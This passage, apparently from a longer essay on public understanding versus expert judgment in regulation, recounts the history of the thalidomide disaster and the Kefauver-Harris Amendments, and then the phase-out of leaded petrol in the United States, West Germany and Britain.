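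The evidence that thalidomide was safe was weak. A standard toxicity test was to find the dose that killed half of a group of animals, and animals survived very large doses of thalidomide. An American pharmacologist who later reviewed the data wondered whether the animals were absorbing much of the drug. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, the early papers on it made claims without any supporting numbers. Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician who did much to expose the drug, later wrote that the 1956 papers had so little scientific value that no journal should have printed them. Grünenthal maintains that it tested the drug to the standards of the time. Historians still dispute which tests it ran and when it first knew of the danger to unborn children.

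### The weeks that mattered

Thalidomide damages an embryo mainly between the 20th and 36th days after fertilisation. For a woman with a regular four-week cycle, that is about six to 22 days after a missed period. Many women would not yet have known that they were pregnant, and there were no home pregnancy tests. Vargesson cites reports that a single 50 mg tablet taken in those weeks can cause birth defects in up to half of pregnancies.

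Arms and legs begin as small buds at about the 26th and 27th days. Scientists have proposed more than 30 explanations of how the drug harms them, and Vargesson's research supports the explanation that it damages blood vessels. New vessels in a limb bud lack the coat of muscle that mature vessels have. In chicken embryos, a chemical relative of thalidomide destroyed uncoated vessels within an hour, and a day later the limbs were severely shortened. On this account, the cells that would have formed the long bones die. If the bud then recovers, a hand can still grow from the tissue at its tip, which would explain why some children have hands attached almost directly to the shoulder, a condition called phocomelia. Earlier exposure generally does worse damage, and the drug can also harm the eyes, ears, heart and kidneys. As many as 40% of the severely affected babies died in infancy.

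The mother may have felt a little drowsy, but nothing else unusual. Her baby was born almost eight months after she took the tablet, by which time she might not remember it or think of it as medicine. The harm was latent in the sense defined in the first section, although the injury was obvious at birth.

Family doctors were not much better able than their patients to see the hazard. Lenz and Knapp (1962) reported in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* that 0.17% of newborn babies in Hamburg, or about one in 590, had the malformations. At that rate, a doctor who attended 50 births a year would have expected to see one such baby in 12 years. He might also have given the tablets to many women who took them later in pregnancy and had healthy children. Several inherited conditions produce similar limbs, so a single case looked like misfortune. Someone could see the pattern only by gathering cases from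 a whole city, or by prescribing the drug to a great many pregnant women and delivering their babies.

### Fallout, numb feet and a father's guess

Germans were worrying about birth defects before thalidomide can have caused many. *Thalidomide scandal*, an encyclopedia article, reports that in 1958 Karl Beck, a former paediatrician in Bayreuth, argued in a local newspaper that nuclear weapons tests were causing deformed limbs. That May, the West German parliament received a question on the subject. The World Socialist Web Site (2012), which is hostile to Grünenthal, says that the drug had caused these injuries and that Beck blamed the wrong thing. The dates make that doubtful, because a woman who bought Contergan in its first week on sale, in the critical stage of pregnancy, would have given birth in late May or June 1958. A few children had been exposed before the launch, but Beck must have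 been writing mostly about deformities with other causes, or about chance variation.

After the Nazis used compulsory records of hereditary disease to sterilise people, West German officials were reluctant to count birth defects, so the government could not easily have settled the matter. People were reasonably worried about fallout, which was a real hazard, but this worry also gave them a ready explanation when babies harmed by thalidomide began to be born.

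Nerve damage in adults was the first warning that pointed to the drug. Some patients who took it for months developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling of the hands and feet. On 31 December 1960 the *British Medical Journal* printed a letter titled "Is Thalidomide to Blame?" from Leslie Florence, a Scottish general practitioner. His patients had been taking the drug for eight months to two years. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* lists cold feet, pale toes, unsteadiness and night cramps among their symptoms. Florence reported that his patients improved after they stopped taking the drug, but other patients did not always recover.

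German doctors already knew that thalidomide could damage nerves, and European manufacturers had put this on their labels. It was the main reason West Germany made the drug available only on prescription. Prosecutors later accused Grünenthal's staff of lying to doctors who asked about nerve damage and paying other doctors to write favourable reports. In its coverage of the trial, the Sydney Morning Herald reported that the nine defendants denied this and insisted they had acted promptly.

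By August 1961 the magazine *Der Spiegel* was reporting the nerve damage to the general public. An attentive German reader could now learn that Contergan might injure people who took it for a long time, but not that it was dangerous in pregnancy. Even this partial knowledge helped Lenz, who was interviewing the parents of deformed babies that November. Many had not mentioned the drug. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* describes how one father said he thought Contergan was the cause, because he had read that it could damage nerves. It was the second time in two days that the drug had come up, and Lenz telephoned another father, Karl Schulte-Hillen, to ask whether his wife had taken it. Schulte-Hillen did not know and had to find out.

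The father's guess was right, but unlike Lenz, he could not test it by comparing many families. Lenz testified years later that he had considered and rejected X-rays, radiation from television sets, fallout and attempted abortions as causes. Time's *Thalidomide on Trial* reports that he showed the court a graph in which cases of phocomelia followed sales of the drug by eight months, as one would expect if the harm is done in the fourth to sixth weeks after fertilisation. Lenz and Knapp also found that other malformations had not become more common, whereas radiation would probably have increased several kinds.

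In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride reached the same conclusion independently, after a midwife, Pat Sparrow, noticed the connection. He had prescribed the drug to his patients and delivered their babies, so he knew which mothers had taken it. In a letter to *The Lancet* in December 1961, he reported severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug, compared with a usual rate of about 1.5%.

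Lenz warned Grünenthal in mid-November and then told a meeting of paediatricians. On 26 November the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* reported the suspicion, and the company withdrew the drug almost immediately. According to the World Socialist Web Site, officials had threatened a ban. Distillers, which sold thalidomide in Britain, withdrew it within days. In Canada the manufacturers warned doctors by letter, but the tablets stayed on sale until March 1962, three months after the German withdrawal. Worldwide, more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects, and an unknown number of pregnancies ended in miscarriage or stillbirth.

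### Frances Kelsey's sixty-day letters

Unlike West Germany and Britain, the United States required companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. Congress passed this law in 1938 in response to the deaths of more than 100 Americans the year before from Elixir Sulfanilamide, an untested liquid medicine that contained a poisonous solvent. The law was a weak form of pre-market approval, because a company could start selling if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days.

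The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide as Kevadon. In recollections published by the FDA, Frances Kelsey said she was given the file because she had joined only a month earlier and her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be easy. All three reviewers found faults. The chemist, Lee Geismar, had trained in Germany and noticed mistakes in the company's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, raised the question of absorption. Kelsey, who assessed the evidence from patients, thought that most of the 30 or so doctors' reports were "more testimonials than scientific studies". They returned the application as incomplete and found further gaps each time Merrell resubmitted it. Warsh (2018) stresses this teamwork because newspapers later credited Kelsey alone.

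Merrell had five tons of the drug in American warehouses and wanted to sell it before Christmas, when sedatives sold best. Its representative, Joseph Murray, telephoned Kelsey repeatedly, and the company complained to her superiors, who supported her.

In early 1961 Kelsey read Florence's letter, which had reached her late, probably because of a postal strike. Murray had seen it too but had not told her. He travelled to Europe and returned with the theory that poor diet might explain the nerve damage. On 25 May Kelsey wrote to him that the company had apparently known of the problem without disclosing it frankly. He thought her letter slightly libellous.

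Kelsey then asked about pregnancy. Doctors had recently learned that some hormones given to prevent miscarriage could masculinise female babies, and that newborn babies could not break down certain drugs. She had studied quinine and embryos. If thalidomide harmed an adult's nerves within a few months, she reasoned, it might harm a foetus exposed for up to nine. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. Murray argued that so many people in other countries used it that somebody would have noticed any problem, much as Emery Hayhurst had argued about leaded petrol in 1925.

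In September 1961 Merrell brought its investigators to a conference, where they criticised the FDA. They stopped when someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data. On 30 November Murray telephoned to say that Grünenthal was withdrawing thalidomide. Kelsey admitted that she was very surprised. Her objections had been theoretical, and she had not been thinking of missing arms or legs.

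Some critics think she was lucky. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* points out that the FDA had never rejected the drug and argues that the agency would probably have approved it eventually. That is plausible, since Merrell had agreed to print warnings about nerve damage and pregnancy on the label, though its proposals never fully satisfied the reviewers. Such a label would have protected women who knew they were pregnant, but the damage begins only a few days after a missed period.

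But Kelsey could withhold approval without predicting the disaster, because the 1938 law put the burden of proof on Merrell and her job was to notice that the company had not met it. Americans benefited because the delay lasted long enough for evidence of injuries to arrive from countries where people were taking the drug. Such a rule was not enough by itself, since Canada also required safety evidence before sale and its officials still allowed the drug to be sold.

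### The tablets already in American homes

American patients received Kevadon even though it was kept off the market. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, companies could distribute unapproved drugs freely to qualified investigators if they labelled them as investigational. Merrell began handing out samples in 1959. It gave Kelsey a list of 30 or 40 investigators, but it had supplied more than 1,000 doctors. Its salesmen had told many of them that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. Many patients did not know that the tablets were experimental, and some of the doctors were unclear about it too.

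About 20,000 Americans received thalidomide in this way. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* counts at least 207 pregnant women among them, while the FDA's historian, John Swann, puts the number at over 600. The FDA found 17 affected babies, and in about seven of those cases the drug had come from abroad. Kelsey thought the count was incomplete because doctors had kept poor records and nobody knew how many pregnancies had ended early. *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, published by an American survivors' group, draws on Jennifer Vanderbes's 2023 book to argue that many more victims were hidden. The group has an interest in a higher number, but the records were so poor that the official figure of 17 is best read as a minimum.

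The undisclosed distribution may also have delayed the discovery in Germany. H. Weicker, a German doctor who suspected the drug, wrote to American hospitals to ask about similar births. Only a centre in Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, had seen any. Weicker believed that the drug was on general sale in the United States, as a letter from the German manufacturer implied, so he expected cases across the country and wrongly took their absence as evidence that thalidomide was not the cause.

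The American authorities were slow to act after the German withdrawal. On 5 December 1961 Merrell wrote only to the few dozen investigators on its official list. It withdrew its application on 8 March 1962 and contacted the remaining doctors that month. FDA staff assumed the company had the matter under control until April, when Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University, returned from Germany with photographs of affected children. Kelsey and a colleague visited her on 6 April. Five days later the FDA asked Merrell for a full list of recipients, and received more than 1,000 names on 25 April. Merrell reported that it had completed the recall on 20 July, almost eight months after Germans read about the danger in a Sunday newspaper.

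In the American case, these months are the best evidence for the comprehension-first view. Officials had reason to believe the drug was dangerous but did not tell the people who might have it at home. A woman who read a clear warning in December could have thrown the tablets away that day.

### A leak and an unexpected law

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because he thought its prices were too high. At his hearings, a former company executive said that some heavily advertised products did not work, and Kefauver took up that issue too. Drug companies, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and members of his own party opposed his 1961 bill. Tobbell's *Allied Against Reform* shows how the industry recruited academic doctors by appealing to their worry that government would interfere in how they treated patients.

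Taussig told a congressional committee about the German children in the spring of 1962, and the *New York Times* and the Associated Press carried reports, but the story faded. Kefauver and his staff then leaked Kelsey's role to the *Washington Post*, as Swann recounts in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Morton Mintz's front-page article on 15 July had a headline about a "heroine" at the FDA who had kept a bad drug off the market.

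Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* suggests that many readers at first thought the story had little to do with them, since the victims were European. That changed when they learned about the samples. In early August President Kennedy warned Americans at a press conference to check their medicine cabinets. Within three weeks of Mintz's article, an ordinary newspaper reader could know that the drug existed, what it did to babies and that it might be in the house. This knowledge meets the standard for public comprehension, and it became available 20 months after Kelsey's team first objected and just after Merrell reported the recall complete.

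Both houses of Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously on 2 October 1962, and Kennedy signed them on 10 October. The table compares the main changes listed in the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, and the related rules on trials, to what had happened with thalidomide.

| Change | Connection with thalidomide |
|---|---|
| The FDA must approve a drug before sale and has 180 days to decide | Close. Silence for 60 days would have put Kevadon on the market |
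| Companies must give the FDA their evidence and plans before testing a drug on people | Close. The FDA had not known about more than 1,000 of the recipients |
| Patients in trials must give consent | Close. Many had not known that the tablets were experimental |
| Companies must report serious side effects after a drug goes on sale | Partial. Merrell had not volunteered what it knew about nerve damage, but the drug was not yet on sale |
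| Companies must prove that a drug works | Slight. Thalidomide did help people sleep |
| The FDA must review whether drugs approved since 1938 work | None |
| The FDA controls prescription drug advertising, inspects factories regularly and limits the sale of generic drugs under expensive new names | Slight. These rules answered Kefauver's complaints about prices, claims and quality |

The best-known change, the requirement to prove effectiveness, therefore came from a dispute over sales claims and had little to do with birth defects. Most of the measures to lower prices, Kefauver's original aim, were cut from the bill. The public's alarm was justified, but it helped pass many provisions that few of the alarmed people had asked for or heard of.

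The Cato Institute quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who think the new law would still not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the required tests on rodents would not have revealed the danger. Mice are less sensitive to the drug than rabbits or monkeys. This is a fair objection to the claim that requiring proof of effectiveness would have prevented the disaster. It is a weaker objection to the rules on trials, which would have shown the FDA who had the tablets and given patients a chance to refuse them.

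Senator Jacob Javits of New York added the consent rule late, after asking whether people knew that they were taking investigational drugs. The rule brought part of the comprehension-first view into a system that experts run. Officials decide whether a drug may be sold, but anyone who tries it before then must know that it is unproven and agree to take it.

### Why Germany and Britain took longer

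West Germany suffered far more than the United States and was slower to require approval. Its first comprehensive medicines law, passed in 1961 before the scandal broke, required companies to register their products but not to prove them safe or effective. West Germany did not pass a law requiring that proof until 1976, and it took effect in 1978. Britain had no general system for approving new medicines when Distillers launched thalidomide. In 1963 the government set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs, a panel of experts under Derrick Dunlop. It had no legal powers, but the industry agreed not to test or sell new drugs without its clearance. Parliament replaced this voluntary arrangement with compulsory licensing in the Medicines Act 1968, which came into force in 1971.

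Public outrage alone does not explain why the United States passed a law in response to thalidomide before West Germany did. The comparison suggests that a bill already waiting in Congress mattered a great deal, though one comparison cannot establish how often disasters lead to laws, which other researchers have tested statistically. Daemmrich (2005), in *Drug Regulation in the United States and Germany*, also points to who could speak for patients. The FDA increasingly claimed that role in the United States, while the medical profession kept it in West Germany, where doctors and companies were used to settling such matters without a strong regulator. Another comparison, *The environments of reproductive and birth defects research*, cautions that historians have treated the two countries as opposites despite similarities in their industries, science and women's health movements.

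The countries also differed in what stopped the drug. Daemmrich's *A Tale of Two Experts*, an article comparing Lenz and Kelsey, attributes the end of widespread use in West Germany to Lenz's decision to publicise the link, after almost 4,000 children had been born with malformed limbs. Lenz held no regulatory office and could not order a company to act, so publicity was his main means of pressure. Kelsey needed no publicity because she could send a letter saying the application was incomplete. Daemmrich finds that both faced threats to their credibility and integrity, though their exposure to political attacks differed.

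East Germany's expert committee on medicines refused to approve thalidomide, and there are no known cases of thalidomide injury among children born there. The public had no part in that decision, which makes it a clearer example of experts acting alone than the American case.

In the United States, an official team withheld approval of thalidomide in 1960, the public learned why in July 1962, and Congress changed the law that October. This refutes the strong claim that government cannot act effectively on a hazard until the public understands it. Kelsey's authority, however, came from a law that Congress had passed in 1938 after the public outcry over Elixir Sulfanilamide. Citizens at that time knew nothing about thalidomide, but they had seen what an untested medicine could do, and their representatives gave officials a general power to demand evidence. Supporters of the comprehension-first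 view can reasonably say that the public had accepted the rule, if not its use in this case. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes the same kind of standing power for advanced AI.

By that argument, citizens need to understand why somebody should check products before sale, but not how each hazard works. The case for checking is much easier to explain than how a drug taken in pregnancy can shorten a baby's arms. Officials would still have a duty to tell people what they find, which the FDA was slow to do in the winter of 1961.

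### Trials, payments and a new generation

The trial of Grünenthal's managers opened in 1968, the year of Britain's Medicines Act, and ended in 1970 without a verdict. No court has convicted the company or anyone in it. Grünenthal paid into a fund for German survivors, and survivors in Britain and Australia sued the distributors. Grünenthal's chief executive apologised only in 2012, without admitting liability. In 2014 an Australian court approved a settlement of A$89 million for 107 people in Australia and New Zealand, and the Australian government formally apologised in November 2023. German survivors receive pensions under a law, and the German federal government's *Zweiter Bericht der Bundesregierung über die Auswirkungen des Vierten Änderungsgesetzes des Conterganstiftungsgesetzes* (2020) reviewed its effects for parliament. Grünenthal now expresses deep regret, and since 2023 its foundation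 has met regularly with the German survivors' association. Many survivors need more help as they age, because joints they have strained for decades are wearing out early.

Doctors still prescribe thalidomide, now for complications of leprosy and for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Under one scheme, S.T.E.P.S., they check that women taking it are not pregnant. In Brazil, where leprosy remains common, some patients have shared their tablets with people who did not know the danger, and children have again been born with the same injuries.

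## How lead was taken out of petrol, 1970 to 2021

By the time the trial of Grünenthal's managers ended in 1970, governments were reconsidering leaded petrol, which American experts had allowed back on sale in 1926. The United States, West Germany and Britain all later removed the lead, but the public played a different part in each. American officials and judges acted under a general law that public concern about pollution had helped to pass. West German officials lowered the lead limit early, on scientific advice. British ministers made slow cuts on expert advice, then, during a public campaign, agreed to remove lead completely.

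### The catalytic converter and the health rule

Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970. To meet its limits on exhaust gases, carmakers adopted the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe with a thin platinum coating that helps turn harmful gases into less harmful ones. Lead covers the platinum and stops it working. GM, which had sold the Ethyl Corporation in 1962, announced in 1970 that it would fit converters and that lead would have to be taken out of petrol. According to Needleman and Gee, Ethyl's managers saw this as a betrayal.

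The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made filling stations stock petrol with at most 0.05 grams of lead a gallon, compared with up to 4 grams in leaded petrol. The rule was meant to protect catalytic converters, and drivers only needed to know which pump to use.

That rule alone would have removed lead slowly, as old cars were scrapped. Some EPA staff also wanted to limit the lead in the petrol that older cars burned, to protect health. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, describe how they came to draft a rule to do this. Hanson had just left graduate school, and Bridbord was a young doctor whom the agency called in because it needed a physician at a press conference. They also saw the health rule as insurance in case somebody invented a converter that could tolerate lead.

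In February 1972 the EPA published its first proposal to limit lead in petrol, which aimed to keep city air below 2 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. Its scientists knew that lead interfered with the body's production of haem, the part of haemoglobin that carries oxygen, particularly above 40 µg/dl in the blood. They calculated that city air with more than 2 micrograms per cubic metre helped to push people over that level. The proposal's weak point was the equation linking lead in air to lead in blood, because the studies behind it had not allowed for other sources of lead.

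Oil and lead companies gave most of the testimony at the public hearings. They argued that as many as 50 refineries might close, that the substitutes for lead could cause cancer, and that nobody had shown a link between lead in petrol and lead in children's blood. Only one small, old refinery later closed, purportedly because of the rule. But the objection about blood was partly justified, and the EPA put seven questions to scientists, including how dangerous settled lead dust was for children. The scientists confirmed that the equation was unreliable but supplied better evidence about dust. Lead from exhausts settled near roads, and small children swallowed it when they put their hands in their mouths. The agency therefore proposed a new version in January 1973 that cut total emissions instead of aiming for a particular level in the air.

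Much of the government still opposed the rule. Elliot Richardson, the secretary of health, wrote that there was "no firm evidence" that lead from petrol harmed the general public. Some specialists in childhood lead poisoning feared that the rule would draw money away from removing old paint, which was causing the worst cases. The companies also put pressure on the two officials. A lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a much better-paid job, and Ethyl's lawyers questioned Bridbord under oath for two days. One senior EPA official called the pair sacrificial lambs. Hanson and Bridbord wrote their account more than 30 years later, about their own success, but it is frank about how little support they had from other experts. The expert-first view is hard to apply to 1972 because experts disagreed about the rule.

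In October 1973 Arab oil producers began an embargo, and American drivers queued for fuel. Refiners need slightly more crude oil to make unleaded petrol that resists knock, so the rule was now easy to attack. On 2 December a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* showed a barrel of oil pouring down a manhole. It put the waste at a million barrels a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, a group of environmental lawyers, had asked a federal court to make the EPA decide whether to issue the health rule, and in October 1973 the court gave the agency 30 days. The EPA issued the rule on 6 December. It was meant to cut lead emissions by 60–65% from their 1971 level by 1980.

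### Ethyl Corp. v. EPA

The Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. Ethyl, DuPont and other companies sued to overturn the EPA's rule on lead in petrol, arguing that lead in the air had poisoned nobody and that the small changes doctors could detect at low doses were not harmful. In January 1975 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington set the rule aside. The full court reheard the case and upheld the rule in March 1976, by five votes to four. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

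The majority's reasoning applies well beyond petrol. They held that to endanger people is to threaten them, so the agency did not have to wait for proof of injury. They wrote that regulation under a precautionary law "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". They also treated danger as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, which is close to the definition of risk in the first section. A small chance of a grave harm could therefore justify action, as could a large chance of a lesser one.

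The majority also allowed the EPA to count lead from petrol together with lead from other sources. If a child's blood contained 30 µg/dl of lead from food and paint and another 12 from traffic, neither amount alone would exceed 40, but the total would. Otherwise, petrol and paint companies could always blame each other.

The burden of proof had rested on the fuel's critics since the 1925 conference. After the 1976 ruling, the EPA still had to justify its rule, but it had less to prove. Four judges still thought the evidence too thin. Their worry is reasonable, since an agency could also use a low standard of proof against a harmless product.

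### Needleman's study of children's teeth

Better evidence of harm came in 1979. Lead in blood mainly reflects recent exposure, so Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist in Boston, measured lead in milk teeth, which record exposure over several years. He and his colleagues collected shed teeth from more than 2,000 young schoolchildren in two towns near the city. Teachers who did not know the results rated the children's behaviour in class. The more lead a group of children had in their teeth, the more often teachers described them as distractible, disorganised or unable to follow instructions.

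The researchers then gave detailed tests to 58 children with high lead levels and 100 with low levels. None of the children had shown signs of lead poisoning. After the researchers allowed for differences such as the parents' intelligence and the mother's education, the high-lead group scored between four and five IQ points lower on average.

The lead industry dismissed this difference as small. It is small for one child, and no parent could notice it, but it has a clear effect across a whole population. If IQ scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, about 23 children in every 1,000 score below 70 and about 23 score above 130. If every child loses five points, about 48 score below 70 and only about 10 score above 130. The number of children with severe difficulties roughly doubles, and the number of exceptionally able children falls by more than half. This harm is latent because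 a school could see it only by comparing its pupils with children who had not taken in the lead.

Critics questioned how Needleman had chosen the children he tested, and whether he had fully separated the effect of lead from that of poverty, since poor children often have more lead in their bodies and lower test scores for other reasons. In 1983 a panel advising the EPA concluded that his results, as he had analysed them, neither proved nor disproved his case. He reanalysed them and reached his original conclusion again. In the early 1990s two psychologists whom lead companies had hired as expert witnesses accused him of scientific misconduct. His university and federal investigators found errors in his work but no misconduct.

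Other researchers have since made the argument less dependent on Needleman. In 2005 a group pooled data from seven studies that had followed children in several countries. IQ fell by about six points as blood lead rose from below 1 µg/dl to 10, and by less over the next 10 µg/dl. These levels were well below the 40 µg/dl above which EPA officials had worried in 1972.

### Lead in petrol and lead in blood

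Under the American rules, the amount of lead in petrol fell by about half between 1976 and 1980, and the average blood lead level of Americans fell by 37%. Government survey teams took blood samples throughout this period, so they could compare the two trends closely.

British ministers were cautious about this result. In May 1982 Kenneth Clarke, then a health minister, told Parliament that the survey did not establish how much blood lead came from petrol, though the two had fallen in close step (Hansard, 1982). Two trends can match by coincidence, and food companies were also using less lead solder in cans. But the size of the fall was hard to reconcile with the British government's own figures. A working party under Patrick Lawther, a British professor of environmental medicine, had estimated that vehicles supplied 10–20% of the lead in city dwellers' blood, and ministers were still quoting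 that estimate in February 1982 (Hansard, 1982). If it had been true of Americans, halving the lead in petrol would have lowered their blood lead by 5–10%. If petrol alone explained the 37% fall, it must have supplied about three-quarters of the lead in blood, including what people took in through dust and food. The true share was probably between these two estimates, since lead from other sources was falling as well.

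Studies from elsewhere also link lead in petrol to lead in blood. In northern Italy, scientists had refiners add lead with an unusual mix of isotopes to petrol, then found that lead in people's blood. A 1999 review of 17 studies on five continents found that blood lead and petrol lead fell together, with a median correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. The later review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* adds 38 reports and some exceptions. In Christchurch, New Zealand, blood lead fell between 1978 and 1984 although the lead content of petrol did not change, so other sources or better laboratory methods must explain that fall. In Mumbai, the lead in each litre of petrol halved over ten years and blood lead stayed about the same. But drivers were burning twice as much petrol, so the total amount of lead had not changed.

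Needleman and Gee report that 77.8% of American children aged one to five had at least 10 µg/dl of lead in their blood in the late 1970s, and 4.4% in the early 1990s. Bridbord and Hanson put the fall at 98% by 1999–2002, which would leave fewer than two children in a hundred above that level. They attribute most of the fall to the removal of lead from petrol and some to reductions in food and paint. The high early figure also explains why scientists had taken so long to find harm at low levels. When almost every child has more than 10 µg/dl, there are few children with less lead to compare them with, which was Patterson's objection to Kehoe's work.

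### The 1985 cost-benefit analysis

The Reagan administration, which wanted to reduce regulation, nearly undid the health rule in the early 1980s. Joel Schwartz, an EPA analyst, helped to save it by showing how closely lead levels in blood had followed those in petrol. In 1985 the agency published a cost-benefit analysis of a further cut in the lead in leaded petrol, from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.1 by January 1986. The table gives its estimates for 1986, in 1983 dollars.

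| Effect in 1986 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in adults, and so fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths | $5.9 billion |
| Less wear on engines and exhausts | $910 million |
| Less medical treatment and remedial teaching for children | $600 million |
| Less of other pollutants, mainly because fewer drivers would ruin their converters | $220 million |
| Better fuel economy | $190 million |
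| **Total benefits** | **$7.8 billion** |
| **Extra cost of refining** | **$610 million** |

The largest estimate, for blood pressure, was the least certain because the research was new, and the EPA did not rely on it to justify the rule. Without it, the benefits still came to about $1.9 billion, roughly three times the cost. The estimate for children was probably too low because it left out the earnings people lose when lead lowers their intelligence. A later study, using the larger fall in blood lead by the end of the century, valued the gain in intelligence at $100 billion to $300 billion for the children born each year.

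The reduction in other pollutants depended on drivers of cars with converters buying unleaded petrol. Leaded petrol was usually six or seven cents a gallon cheaper, and some of them bought it instead. American cars that needed unleaded fuel had narrower filler pipes to prevent this, but drivers widened the pipes or used funnels. *Lead in the Environment* (1983), a report by Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, cites their behaviour as a reason never to let leaded petrol be the cheaper fuel. The drivers may not have known what a converter did, or may have known and preferred to save money. Either way, a rule that relied on each motorist to choose unleaded petrol was weaker than one that removed lead from all petrol. Leaded petrol for road cars went off sale in the United States at the end of 1995.

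### West Germany's early limits

West Germany limited petrol to 0.4 grams of lead a litre from 1972, when 0.6 was usual, and to 0.15 from 1976. The Royal Commission describes the reasons as precautionary and health-related. Nigel Haigh, a specialist in European environmental policy who contributed to Needleman and Gee's chapter, writes that the government acted on scientific advice "without much public pressure". This is the clearest case for the expert-first view in the history of leaded petrol, because officials made a large cut before Needleman had published anything about teeth and before any mass campaign. They kept to their timetable through the oil crisis. Refiners and carmakers had predicted heavy costs, but later researchers found the economic effect insignificant.

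German readers could already have heard of the hazard, however. In the same chapter, a preliminary study of newspapers by Hans von Storch and colleagues found that the German press had begun to report the health dangers of leaded petrol in the 1960s, while comparable British articles were about smog. The environment was also a prominent subject in German politics by the early 1970s. But there is no sign that the public had demanded these limits or that ministers waited to find out whether people understood them.

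The German limit also led the rest of Europe to restrict lead, though less strictly. A 1978 European directive set a maximum of 0.4 grams for member states from 1981. It also barred them from setting a limit below 0.15 grams, so that one country's rules could not keep out another's cars. Britain had been among the governments arguing for this minimum, which later prevented it from requiring lead-free petrol.

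Concern about a different hazard led Germany to take the last step in removing lead from petrol. In the early 1980s Germans were alarmed that air pollution was killing their forests. Cars needed catalytic converters to cut the nitrogen oxides that were partly responsible, and converters needed unleaded petrol. The government introduced the fuel in 1984, required every filling station to stock it in 1985 and made it cheaper than leaded petrol in 1986. Worry about trees thus helped to protect children from lead, which is further reason not to judge the size of a hazard by whether the public is worried about it.

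### Britain's slow cuts

Britain also began with scientific advice, when the government's Chief Medical Officer recommended in 1971 that lead in the air should not rise further. Haigh dates the decision to reduce lead in petrol to that year, though the Royal Commission found that ministers announced the programme only in 1972. As in Germany, there was little public pressure, but the results were very different.

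The British plan aimed only to hold total emissions at their 1971 level while traffic grew. The first cut, from 0.84 grams a litre to 0.64 in January 1973, had no practical effect because oil companies were already using less than that. Emissions rose from 7,300 tonnes in 1971 to a peak of 8,400. The government then postponed the second cut because of the oil crisis, and emissions did not fall below the 1971 level until 1981. By then Germany had been at 0.15 grams for five years, and Britain had only just reached 0.4. Haigh suggests that ministers were in less of a hurry because Europe's largest lead additive factory was in Britain. The comparison shows that when officials are left to decide, they can make a fast cut or a nominal one, depending on what they are trying to achieve and whose costs they consider.

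Lawther's working party reported in 1980 that it could not reach a clear conclusion about whether small amounts of lead affected children's intelligence. It still advised reducing emissions, and in May 1981 the government announced a limit of 0.15 grams of lead per litre by the end of 1985. The health and environment departments had wanted lead-free petrol but lost the argument to the transport and energy departments and the Treasury.

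### What letters, polls and sales measure

Des Wilson, an experienced campaigner who had run the housing charity Shelter, led the Campaign for Lead-Free Air (CLEAR), and a wealthy supporter paid for it. A paper from the Oxford Lead Symposium dates its launch to January 1981. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain's campaign to banish toxic lead from gasoline revs up* describes it as newly launched in February 1982, when 150 MPs supported its aims. Nader's *The Clean Air Battle in England*, written just after the campaign's success in April 1983, describes the movement as 14 months old, which also dates its start to February 1982. The organisation may have existed for a year before the public heard much of it.

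In February 1982 *The Times* printed a letter in which the Chief Medical Officer had privately warned colleagues about lead in petrol. In a Commons exchange published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, the Labour leader, Michael Foot, asked Thatcher whether hundreds of thousands of children might be suffering brain damage. She replied by pointing to the cuts in lead already announced. As with thalidomide in the United States, newspaper readers learned what an official had concluded only through a leak.

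CLEAR's polls showed that about 90% of the public and 60% of family doctors wanted lead out of petrol. Yet the transport department received only 82 letters on the subject in the first four months of 1982, and Hansard records another 18 in May, or about 20 a month while the campaign was getting under way. A minister could cite the letters as evidence that few people cared, and Wilson could reply that the polls showed wide support for removing lead.

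The two figures measure different things, so they do not conflict. Answering a poll takes little effort, and few people will tell an interviewer that they favour putting a poison in petrol. Respondents can support removing lead without knowing how it reaches children, or that unleaded fuel might cost a little more. The polls are therefore good evidence that the public would accept removal, but weak evidence that people understood the risk or were strongly concerned about it. They also come from a book by Wilson, who had a strong motive to publicise a large majority.

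Writing a letter takes effort, and the writer has to know which department to address. Eighty-two people wrote, some of them possibly on behalf of organisations, and we can infer almost nothing from that number about how many others agreed. Concerned parents could also have written to their MP, a newspaper or another ministry. In November 1982 Clarke told the Commons that he continued to receive "many letters" asking for lead-free petrol (Hansard, 1982).

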